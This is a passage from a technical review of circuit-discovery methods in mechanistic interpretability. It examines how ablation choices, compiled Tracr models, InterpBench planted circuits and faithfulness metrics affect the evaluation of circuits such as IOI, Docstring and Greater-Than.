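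| Output | 0 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

The head receives its ones and zeros from the first MLP and the token positions directly from the input. Unlike the heads in GPT-2, which can only attend backward, this one can attend in both directions, so it has to compare positions to exclude later tokens. The edge from the input to the head also carries the tokens themselves, but the head doesn't use them.

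### Why the ablation changed the score

Conmy and colleagues counted the edge from the input to the head as part of the correct circuit. They then tested three methods with two ablations and got these AUCs for recovering edges.

| Method | X-Proportion, corrupted activations | X-Proportion, zeros | Reverse, corrupted activations | Reverse, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
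| Subnetwork Probing | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) trace the difference to the position information that the disputed edge carries. Suppose the corrupted input is x, b, x, a. Its tokens differ from those of a, x, b, x, but its positions are still 0, 1, 2, 3. Resampling the edge therefore gives the head the same position information as before, and the output stays at 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5.

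Zero-ablating the edge removes the positions that the head compares. The head would then attend equally to all four tokens and to the marker that Tracr places at the start of every input, and would output 2/5, or 0.4, at every position. The edge is therefore essential under zero ablation but irrelevant under resampling. The edge from the first MLP to the head matters under both methods. Resampling it from the input x, b, x, a would change the output to 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5.

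Resampling the disputed edge has no effect, so ACDC removes it at any threshold above zero. This removal counts as an error if the reference circuit includes the edge.

The same reasoning probably explains the even lower score on Reverse. To reverse a list, a model must compute each token's new position, which depends only on its current position and the length of the list. If all the lists are equally long, resampling does not change this part of the computation, so a search will discard it. ACDC would score exactly 0.200 if it found 3 of the 15 reference edges with no false positives and recovered the other 12 only by keeping the whole graph.

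The methods also differed in what they ablated. ACDC tests edges, but Subnetwork Probing and HISP score nodes. Conmy and colleagues converted the node results to edges by including every edge between two important nodes. In X-Proportion, the input and the second-layer head are both necessary, so this conversion always includes the edge between them, even under resampling. Subnetwork Probing recovered the nodes of both circuits perfectly, so the conversion also explains why it fell short under zero ablation.

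Miller and colleagues corrected both mismatches by adapting Subnetwork Probing and HISP to work on edges and redefining the correct circuit as the edges that matter under resampling. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly. This is not very surprising for ACDC, because the reference now contains the edges its test is designed to detect. It is a stronger result for the other two, which use gradients and could have ranked the edges wrongly.

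The scrambled positional embeddings that Conmy and colleagues describe should have made resampling disrupt the positions too, so ACDC should have kept the disputed edge. Miller and colleagues do not discuss this discrepancy. The low AUCs suggest that the runs behind them did not include the scrambling, but neither paper settles this.

### Do the prompts define a circuit?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not define an optimal circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task. In X-Proportion, the correct circuit depends on whether we count working out each token's position as part of the task. If we do, the zero-ablation circuit is correct, and if not, the resampling circuit is.

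*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge during post-training, expresses the underlying distinction formally. It splits a head's output at position t on input x into two parts:

hₜ(x) = μₜ + δₜ(x)

Here μₜ is the average over a reference set of inputs and δₜ(x) is the deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only δₜ(x). The same split applies to the signal on an edge. For the position information in X-Proportion, δₜ(x) is always zero, so mean ablation leaves it intact, as resampling does. Mean ablation does so only if the average is computed separately for each position. Averaging over positions too would give every position the same signal, and the head could no longer distinguish them.

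The prompts also affect what stays constant. With lists of different lengths or scrambled positions, resampling would detect edges that it otherwise misses. A task definition therefore needs to specify the clean prompts, the source of the replacement values and the rule for using them.

Both versions of the X-Proportion circuit fit the same three-line program and differ only in whether they list an input that never changes, so the example doesn't show that circuits are arbitrary. It is also easier to choose an ablation once the researcher has a precise question. Zero ablation is the right choice for finding everything the model needs to produce the output from scratch, and resampling is right for explaining why the output differs between two inputs.

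The evidence is mixed on how much the choice of ablation matters in trained models. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) examines how protein language models detect repeated sequences. In one of them, ESM-3, several ways of corrupting the input led to circuits with a shared core, and the choice of corruption affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it revealed. The experiment did not vary the type of ablation.

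*Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, found its circuits with resample ablation and then tested some with mean ablation. On the Docstring task, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B fell to an accuracy of 0.00 in this test, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. The paper therefore limits its claims to the ablation used to find the circuits, and notes that circuits that still work under a different ablation generally keep most of the graph.

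### Consequences for benchmarks

A benchmark that scores methods against a known circuit must state which ablation makes that circuit correct. Otherwise it can penalise a method for finding a circuit that is correct under a different ablation. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) defines circuit evaluation relative to a patching setting, which specifies what to replace and where the replacement values come from.

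Matching the ablation to the reference can make a test less relevant to how a method is used in practice. Bhaskar and colleagues report that Edge Pruning recovers both Tracr circuits perfectly, but they switched to zero ablation for this test, following Conmy and colleagues, and resampled in all their experiments on language models. The perfect scores therefore do not come from the version of the method they used on GPT-2 and CodeLlama. The two programs also needed different training settings. X-Proportion took 720 steps, while Reverse took 6,000, after they had found it hard to set the strength of the sparsity penalty. On a model whose circuit is unknown, a user could not tune these settings by checking the result against the correct circuit.

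The same issue arises with circuits traced by hand. Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found no two identical. The original IOI study tested its circuit by replacing whole heads with their averages at specific token positions, while ACDC resamples single edges at all positions. When ACDC's IOI circuit differs from the human one, some of the difference may come from these choices rather than from errors in either circuit.

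Correcting the mismatch also makes the Tracr test less informative. Conmy and colleagues' scores appeared to rank the three methods, but all three score perfectly in the corrected comparison. Testing on two tiny programs can reveal a faulty method or reference, but it cannot show which of several working methods is best.

### How closely compiled models resemble trained ones

Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". A compiled model keeps each variable in its own dimensions, while trained models probably reuse dimensions for several features. RASP heads either select a position or ignore it, and RASP programs produce definite outputs, whereas many components of a language model only make certain words somewhat more or less likely. A method might also fail on a compiled model but work on trained ones, because it relies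 on properties that only trained models have.

Compiled models also make it easy to choose a threshold. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC with zero ablation recovered the circuit at any threshold above zero. This works because irrelevant edges in these models have no effect, whereas many edges in GPT-2 Small have small effects.

Tracr weights are so regular that another network can learn to translate them back into RASP code. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) trained a model to do this. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and over 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. A discovery method could benefit from the same regularity without being any better at analysing trained models.

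Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared compiled and trained models directly. They applied three strict statistical tests to the circuits for the six tasks in the ACDC paper:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about equally often.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model.
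- Minimality: every edge in the circuit should matter more than edges added at random.

Both Tracr circuits passed all three tests, but none of the four circuits from trained models did. The induction circuit passed two, Docstring passed only minimality, and IOI and Greater-Than passed none. About half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. Mistakes by the people who traced the circuits may partly explain these failures. Still, a method validated only on compiled models has not yet been tested on a circuit whose boundary is this unclear.

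Making compiled models more realistic can remove their main advantage, which is that the source program describes exactly how they work. Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream of X-Proportion from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting its performance. When they compressed a sorting model in the same way, it remained almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's, so the program was no longer an exact description of what the model did. The compressed model seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the original used a separate dimension for each possible position.

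Another approach is to train a new model to run the program with the same circuit, which gives more natural weights. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tried this with 30 RASP programs in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* and kept only the 8 models that passed their checks. They know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

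## Planted circuits: whether methods find them and whether scores recognise them

The models Tan and colleagues trained extend an existing benchmark, InterpBench. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained the benchmark's 86 small transformers, each to perform a task with a circuit chosen in advance. Of these planted circuits, 85 came from compiled Tracr programs, and the last is a simplified version of the human-identified IOI circuit.

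### Training a model to contain a circuit

The training method, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), uses the compiled model, which already runs the program, and a new transformer. The new transformer has up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled model usually has one or two. Before training, the researchers map every working component of the compiled model to a component in the same layer of the new one, picking heads at random. The unmapped components should not affect the computation.

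Each round of training takes two inputs, a base and a source, and updates the weights three times. In the benchmark's X-Proportion task, for example, the base could be a, x, b, x and the source could be x, b, x, a.

1. Pick a working component, such as the MLP that marks each x. Run both models on the base, but give this component the output it has on the source. The compiled model now returns 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5. Adjust the new model's weights to bring its output closer to that.
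2. Pick an unmapped component of the new model and replace its output in the same way. The target is the correct answer for the base, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, because this component should make no difference.
3. Run the new model on the base without replacing anything, and adjust it towards the same correct answer.

Write H for the compiled model, L for the new one, b for the base, s for the source and y for the correct answer. Let M[V←s](b) be the output of model M on b when component V has its value from s. The three losses are then

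match = Loss(H[V←s](b), L[V′←s](b))

strictness = Loss(y, L[U←s](b))

behaviour = Loss(y, L(b))

where V′ is the component of L mapped to V, and U is an unmapped component. The older method, interchange intervention training, has no strictness loss. It never intervenes on unmapped components, so they can take over part of the work while the model still passes every test.

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until they passed both intervention tests on every validation input. The strictness loss needed a weight of 0.4 to 10, depending on the task, and X-Proportion needed the highest. The trained models' weights look much more natural than compiled ones. For X-Proportion, the KL divergence between the model's weight histogram and that of an ordinarily trained model is 0.16 for the SIIT model and 6.87 for the Tracr model.

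### Do the unused components stay unused?

Gupta and colleagues replaced the output of one component at a time and counted how often the model's answer changed. With resampling, no unmapped component in the 16 models changed more than 9% of the answers, and in 12 of the models none had a measurable effect. Most mapped components changed every answer. In models trained without the strictness loss, some unmapped components had large effects. Mean ablation gave much the same result as resampling.

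Under zero ablation, components outside the planted circuits (unmapped components) still affected the output. In a model that compares the shares of opening and closing brackets, zero-ablating the median unmapped component changed 75% of the answers. The strictness loss requires only that an unmapped component's effect stay the same from one input to the next, so the component can still supply a constant that later layers rely on. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may be "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

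They also removed all the unmapped components at once, leaving only the planted circuit. With mean ablation, the classification models kept between 63% and 100% of their answers. The X-Proportion model, which outputs a number between 0 and 1, kept none of its answers to within the tolerance of 0.05 and only 84% to within 0.25, which is a large error on that scale. Training had replaced unmapped components one at a time, so several of them could still matter jointly. For 69 models added later, the researchers replaced a random half of the unmapped components together to discourage them from backing each other up. The 16 models used to compare discovery methods did not have this protection.

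### Which methods found the circuits

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 models and calculated the AUC for recovering edges. The table compares ACDC with each of the other four. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score exceeds a randomly chosen score from the other method. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and Gupta and colleagues call anything above 0.71 large.

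| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size in ACDC's favour |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Subnetwork Probing on nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |

ACDC clearly beat EAP and the node version of Subnetwork Probing. It was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG, which was indistinguishable from the edge version of Subnetwork Probing (p = 0.31). The paper concludes that ACDC is "substantially better" than both versions of Subnetwork Probing, but its advantage over the edge version has an effect size of 0.541, which is below the paper's own threshold for a "small" effect. The p-value of 0.028 for that comparison would also miss the 0.005 cut-off under a standard correction for ten pairwise comparisons.

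The p-values are odd given the effect sizes. Gupta and colleagues name an unpaired test, but with 16 models per method and an effect size of 0.541, that test would give a p-value of about 0.7. The reported p-values look more like those of a paired test, which compares the methods model by model and can detect a slight advantage that recurs on most models.

Some of the differences may come from the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the models, possibly because they had trained the models until they performed perfectly. This could explain EAP's poor results, although EAP-IG also uses gradients and did well. The node version of Subnetwork Probing again had to count every edge between two selected nodes. ACDC's lead did not hold on a model that checks whether each word's length is odd or even, where every method except EAP beat it, and nobody has explained why.

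Tan and colleagues reran the five methods on 16 planted circuits that they had set aside for testing. EAP-IG had the highest median AUC when they computed it from circuits of ten fixed sizes, but ACDC had the highest when they used every available threshold. The circuits and scores were largely the same in both analyses, so which method came first depended on how they drew the curve.

They also showed that a method can have a high AUC and still select many wrong edges when the correct circuit is small. The median planted circuit had 5.7% of the model's edges. Their own method, Graph Circuit Learning, trains a neural network on models with known circuits and then applies it to new models. It reached a median AUC of 0.946. But when they allowed it no more edges than the planted circuit has, a median of 53% of the edges it selected were correct, and it found 46% of the planted edges. ACDC and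 EAP did better on both measures despite slightly lower AUCs.

Most errors on InterpBench are missing edges. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), they account for 75% of EAP-IG's errors over 16 models and 72% of EAP's. EAP-IG missed an average of 1.65 edges per model.

### Does failure on planted circuits predict failure on language models?

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as "a worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that cannot recover circuits in its models will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. They also warn that results on such small, single-purpose models may not hold for larger ones.

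Planted circuits should be easy to find, so a method that misses one might well miss a circuit in GPT-2 too. In the planted IOI model, resampling the median component of the circuit changes 99% of the answers, and resampling a component outside it changes almost none. The difference is much smaller in GPT-2 Small, where Gupta and colleagues found that resampling a component of the human IOI circuit changes 2.8% of the answers on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it. (They left out the first MLP, which the human study did not examine, although resampling it changes nearly all the answers.)

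But a method can also fail on a planted model because of something language models do not share, such as unusually small gradients. Results from Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is a practical concern. They trained a model with a planted IOI circuit and tested methods on it and on ordinary language models. They scored the methods by AUC on the planted circuit and by CMD, where 0 is best, on the language models.

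| Method | AUC, planted IOI | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 Small | CMD, IOI in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Exact patching of every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Exact patching did worse than chance on the planted circuit but better than every other method on GPT-2 Small. Information flow routes, a method based on the similarity between what one component writes and what another reads, recovered the planted circuit fairly well but did worse than chance on Gemma.

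This evidence comes from only one planted model, and exact patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. AUC and CMD also measure different things. Still, the worst-case claim is that a method that finds inaccurate circuits in planted models will find unfaithful circuits in language models, and exact patching is a counterexample. EAP-IG did well on both the planted model and language models, so planted circuits remain useful for finding faults in a method. A poor result is a reason to look for the cause before discarding the method.

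### Choosing between two circuits of the same size

On a new task, researchers choose among candidate circuits by their faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits with the same number of edges. They used ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks in trained language models: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym, in which GPT-2 Small predicts the letters of an acronym. Each task had a reference circuit, which was planted for the InterpBench tasks and traced by hand for the other four.

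They gave every circuit two scores. Faithfulness, F, is the negative KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, with resample, mean or zero ablation outside the circuit. Held-out behaviour, Q, is the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, even when that answer is wrong. For Greater-Than, Q is instead how often the predicted year is late enough. Q always uses resample ablation, whichever ablation F uses.

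Call the circuit with the higher Q the better one, B, and the other the worse one, W. Faithfulness misranks the pair if

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Geng and colleagues first studied this without any discovery method. In each reference circuit, they replaced between one edge and 75% of the edges with random edges from outside the circuit. For Acronym, they swapped whole heads instead. The next table shows how often faithfulness misranked a reference circuit and an edited version of it, and in how many of those errors the circuit ranked higher had a Q at least five percentage points lower.

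| Ablation used for F | Planted: misranked, of 1,769 pairs | Planted: loss of 5 points or more | Hand-traced: misranked, of 630 pairs | Hand-traced: loss of 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 50 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Mean | 84 | 1 | 104 | 35 |
| Zero | 539 | 364 | 158 | 86 |

Faithfulness was a good indicator of whether a planted circuit had been damaged when it was measured with resampling, but often not when it was measured with zero ablation. This fits the earlier finding that unmapped components in InterpBench models supply constants, which zero ablation deletes.

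Comparing edited circuits with one another produced more errors. With resampling, faithfulness misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of these pairs on the language-model tasks and between 0.7% and 16.3% on the planted ones. On Greater-Than, the error rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zero ablation, which is worse than chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score had a Q 25.5 points lower on average. On IOI, mean ablation caused more errors than zero ablation (24.7% against 19.5%), so the worst ablation method depends on the task.

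Geng and colleagues then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and the edge version of Subnetwork Probing 30 times each on every task, keeping each circuit the same size as the reference. They compared circuits that the same method found for the same task. These are the results with resampling.

| Method | Language-model tasks: misranked | Average loss in Q | Planted tasks: misranked | Average loss in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
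| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 7.2% | 0.32 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 2.5% | 0.11 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 8.4% | 0.34 points |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 16.2% | 0.12 points |

A method can have a high misranking rate and still find good circuits. EAP-IG has the highest rate on the language-model tasks, partly because many of its circuits are almost equally good and so hard to rank. On all ten planted tasks, its circuits matched at least 99.7% of the model's answers on average, while EAP's matched only 26% on one task and 59% on another.

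Switching to another metric did not help much. On the language-model tasks, pooled over all four methods, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%.

### The proposed cause

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. If a circuit includes an attention head but only three of its twenty incoming edges, the other seventeen carry substituted signals during evaluation. The head computes as usual, but from a mixture of inputs it would never receive in the full model, so it may attend to the wrong position. Some circuits are less sensitive to these substitutions than others, and can score higher for that reason.

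To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits from the discovery runs that differed in Q by at least half a point and that faithfulness misranked on both the validation and the held-out prompts. They then restored the full model's signals on some of the edges outside the circuits, choosing at random which receiving components to restore. They tried ten random selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the eligible components down to 5%. A selection counted as a success if it corrected the ranking on the validation prompts and, unchanged, on the held-out prompts.

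They corrected 96 of the 100 rankings, including 49 of the 50 that had arisen with resampling. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the components was enough, typically one component with 17 incoming edges. The circuits stayed the same throughout, so the substituted signals must have influenced the rankings.

It is less clear how much of the misranking they explain. Each pair had up to 50 attempts, and a single success was enough. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls and did not report how often the same procedure would reverse a correct ranking. If it reversed correct rankings nearly as often as it fixed wrong ones, the experiment would show only that close rankings are easy to flip. The researchers also point out that restored signals can supply information that a circuit would not compute by itself.

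### How good is the yardstick?

All of this depends on Q fairly measuring which circuit is better. Q is a sensible choice in one respect, because an explanation of a model should also reproduce the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* likewise scores a circuit against the model's own choice among a set of candidate answers, rather than against the correct answer.

But Q is itself a score under resample ablation, so it is subject to the same context distortion that Geng and colleagues blame for misranking. It also favours resampling. Some disagreement is inevitable when F uses zero ablation and Q uses resampling, just as the two ablations led to different correct circuits for X-Proportion. The 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that the two ablations rank circuits very differently. A researcher who wanted to include constant contributions in the circuit could reasonably reject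 Q's ranking instead of F's.

When both scores use resampling, they differ only in their prompts and in what they count. Q depends only on the top answer, whereas KL divergence takes in all the probabilities. For example, if the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49, one circuit might give them 0.49 and 0.51, and another 0.90 and 0.10. The KL divergence is 0.0008 for the first circuit and 0.49 for the second, so the first is far more faithful by that measure. But only the second gives the model's top answer, "Mary", so Q ranks it higher. Such misrankings are weak evidence against faithfulness, since the first circuit arguably describes the model better.

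Many of the differences in Q are also tiny. Geng and colleagues tested each circuit on 100 prompts with three sets of substitute signals, which makes 300 answers on most of the language-model tasks. Among the 959 misranked pairs of discovered circuits on these tasks, the median difference was 0.67 points, or two answers in 300. Only 36 pairs differed by five points or more. If two circuits are equally good, chance differences between the prompt sets will misrank them about half the time, apart from ties. The range of 13.2% to 24.4% therefore mostly measures how often faithfulness fails to separate circuits of nearly equal quality, rather than how often a researcher would pick a seriously worse one.

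On some tasks, Q is a weak measure of circuit quality. The Docstring reference circuit matches only 34% of the model's answers, so comparisons on that task are mostly between circuits that do not work. Another task, with a planted circuit, is to return the last item of a list and fill the other positions with zeros. On this task, edited circuits missing three quarters of their original edges still matched 90% of the answers, probably because most answers are zero.

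For the planted tasks, Tan and colleagues could also score a circuit more directly, by the share of planted edges it contains. This score ranked methods differently from CPR and CMD, which measure faithfulness. Both versions of Subnetwork Probing beat Graph Circuit Learning on CPR and CMD, but on overlap with the planted edges, Graph Circuit Learning did about as well as the edge version and better than the node version. Subnetwork Probing optimises for behaviour, which a subgraph can preserve without containing the planted edges.

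## Testing published circuits again with different ablations

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small by hand and sorted its 26 attention heads into seven groups.

### The human IOI circuit

The algorithm attributed to the circuit finds all the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. On "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", different heads carry out these steps as follows.

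- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before.
- Previous token heads and induction heads detect the repetition by another route. A previous token head records, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before it. Induction heads at the second "John" use this record.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) act at the final word, "to". They pick up the signal that "John" is a repeat and steer the next group's attention away from it.
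- Name mover heads attend from the final word to the remaining name and copy it, which raises the logit of "Mary".
- Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to.
- Backup name movers take over the copying if someone ablates the main name movers.

The full model does not always succeed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured its accuracy on IOI at 79.7%.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by keeping each of its 26 heads intact only at the token positions where it acts and replacing all other head activations with averages. They computed the averages over prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", using about seven prompts per template. They left the MLPs intact, reasoning that the task mostly involves moving information between tokens. The circuit's average logit difference was 87%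 of the full model's. Unlike the faithfulness score of Hanna and colleagues, this ratio does not subtract the fully ablated model's performance.

### Six choices behind one score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller and colleagues break down a test like this into six choices.

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail in the graph | Heads and MLPs, separate query, key and value inputs, neurons, learned features | Heads |
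| What to replace | Nodes, edges, whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample, random noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Corrupt a clean run |
| Where to intervene | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

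The last two choices interact. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers can run the model on a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean activations, or run it on the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit. The first test is more lenient because clean signals can leave the restored nodes along connections that the circuit does not include. Replacing whole paths would be the most precise option, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues did not try it.

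They then kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the test. Wang and colleagues had tested the circuit by ablating nodes, although it specifies edges. Ablating every edge outside the circuit instead gave substantially higher scores. When the test used both edges and the specified token positions, which matches the proposed circuit most closely, the median score was well above 100%. The connections left out of the circuit must therefore, on balance, have pushed the model away from the right answer.

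Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Scores also rose steadily as more prompts were averaged. These results are consistent, because resampling amounts to averaging over a single prompt. A single prompt puts particular names, such as Gary and Nora, into the ablated heads, and an average over seven prompts still contains traces of them. In a larger set, the individual names probably cancel out.

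Keeping the circuit's heads intact at every token position consistently lowered the score, even though it left more of the model untouched. The circuit also scored higher on some name orders than others. If A is the answer and B the repeated name, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the order BABA, while starting with "Mary and John" gives ABBA. The circuit scored higher on BABA prompts. The algorithm attributed to it treats both orders alike, which suggests that the algorithm leaves something out.

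### The order of averaging

Researchers must also choose how to combine the scores of many prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores on the IOI circuit.

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
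| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 187.5% |

The circuit's logit difference is off by 1 on both prompts, in opposite directions. These errors cancel in the ratio of the means, which is 2.25 / 2.25, or 100%, so the circuit looks perfect. The mean of the ratios is 187.5%. It counts the second error eight times as much as the first because the model's own logit difference is one-eighth as large on the second prompt.

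The real circuit's scores vary widely too. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

### Docstring and Sports Players

The original test of the Docstring circuit resampled nodes at all token positions and counted how often the right argument got the highest logit. Miller and colleagues varied the method and again found large changes in the circuit's scores. When they ablated edges, the circuit scored much higher with mean activations than with resampled ones. They suggest that its discoverers would have trusted it less if they had resampled edges, and more if they had used means. Restricting the circuit to its specified token positions produced low scores, although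 the same restriction had raised scores on IOI. Apparently, much of the circuit's computation happens at positions that its description omits.

The Sports Players circuit comes from the language model Pythia 2.8B. The model reads a line stating that Tiger Woods plays golf, followed by "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of", and should answer "football". Every athlete in the test plays football, baseball or basketball, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time, which is roughly the model's accuracy when everything is mean-ablated.

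With resampling, the accuracy of both the fully ablated model and the circuit fell to 0%. The corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, such as Babe Ruth, so the resampled activations supply a wrong answer. This result does not refute the original study, which was designed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

### Worst-case inputs

An average can hide prompts on which a circuit fails badly. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for such prompts in the IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than circuits. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, resampled every edge outside the circuit for all one million pairs, and measured the KL divergence from the full model.

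In these mixed pairs, the two IOI sentences could differ in place and object as well as names. The researchers who found the circuits had used more closely matched prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also tested a million matched pairs. For comparison, choosing between the two names at random gives a divergence of about 0.69.

| Circuit | Mixed pairs: mean | Mixed pairs: maximum | Matched pairs: mean | Matched pairs: 99th percentile | Matched pairs: maximum |
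|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The worst mixed pair for IOI combined "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with a corrupted prompt in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives away a drink. The model's top answer was "Tiffany". The circuit's was "them", which would naturally complete the corrupted prompt, where Daniel is giving something to two other people. "Them" was the circuit's top answer in eight of the ten worst pairs. On Docstring, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file", and the circuit's answer was "file" in all seven.

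The researchers noticed that the IOI circuit did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace, and they speculated that components outside the circuit respond to romantic contexts. The ten worst pairs are weak evidence for this, since four of them contain the same sentence about Erica and Justin. Grouping all the prompts by object also shows high divergences for kisses and necklaces, but some other objects have high divergences too. Nobody has found the components responsible.

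The mixed pairs are a harsh test. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend them on the grounds that the proposed IOI mechanism does not depend on the place or object. But changing the object can affect the probability of words such as "the" or "them", which count towards the KL divergence even though Wang and colleagues were not trying to explain them. Matching the pairs cut the mean divergence on IOI by almost 90%, so most of the divergence came from the mixing.

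The matched pairs are a fairer test, but the IOI circuit still fails on some of them. In all ten bad cases the researchers list, the model named the right person and the circuit named the repeated one, which is the error the algorithm is meant to prevent. The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst mixed pairs.

Finding the worst prompt would require testing every prompt, but a modest sample is enough to estimate how bad the worst few percent are. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a formula for the sample size needed. With 2,437 independent samples, for example, the sample's 96th percentile has a 99% chance of being at least as high as the true 95th percentile.

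### Formal hypothesis tests

Both compiled circuits passed the three strict tests by Shi and colleagues, but the circuits from trained models fell short. To pass the equivalence test, a circuit had to outperform the full model on close to half of prompts, within ten percentage points of 50%. The IOI circuit outperformed the full model on 24% of prompts, Docstring on 10%, Greater-Than on 7% and induction on 3%.

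The IOI figure is hard to reconcile with the median of well over 100% that Miller and colleagues found, which implies that the circuit outperformed the model on most prompts. Both groups ablated edges, but Shi and colleagues used different prompts and followed the ACDC set-up, which ignores token positions.

In the independence test, Shi and colleagues found that the model's performance without the circuit was still related to the full model's performance for IOI (p = 0.01), Docstring (p = 0.01) and Greater-Than (p < 0.001). They detected no relationship for induction (p = 0.67), but they did not measure how often the test would miss a real one.

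The minimality test needs a baseline for how much removing an unnecessary edge changes performance. Shi and colleagues created one by adding a random path to the circuit, removing one of the new edges and recording the change in performance. They repeated this 10,000 times for IOI and Greater-Than, then checked whether removing each original edge changed performance more than removing 90% of the added ones did. The main text reports that the Docstring circuit passed, but this is doubtful because, according to an appendix, fewer than half of its edges stood out from the random ones.

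Shi and colleagues also ran two milder tests. In the first, a circuit had to be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a given size. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the Docstring and induction circuits passed against those with 30%. This is good evidence that the circuits are not arbitrary, though a random circuit that lacks a tenth of the edges will usually lack some important ones.

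In the second test, removing any of the four circuits did more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But for IOI and Greater-Than, removing the circuit also did more harm than removing the entire model when the ablation used resampling, though not when it used zeros. Resampling the entire model reproduces its normal run on the corrupted prompt, whereas resampling only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts, which may do more harm.

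### Choosing the replacement value by optimisation

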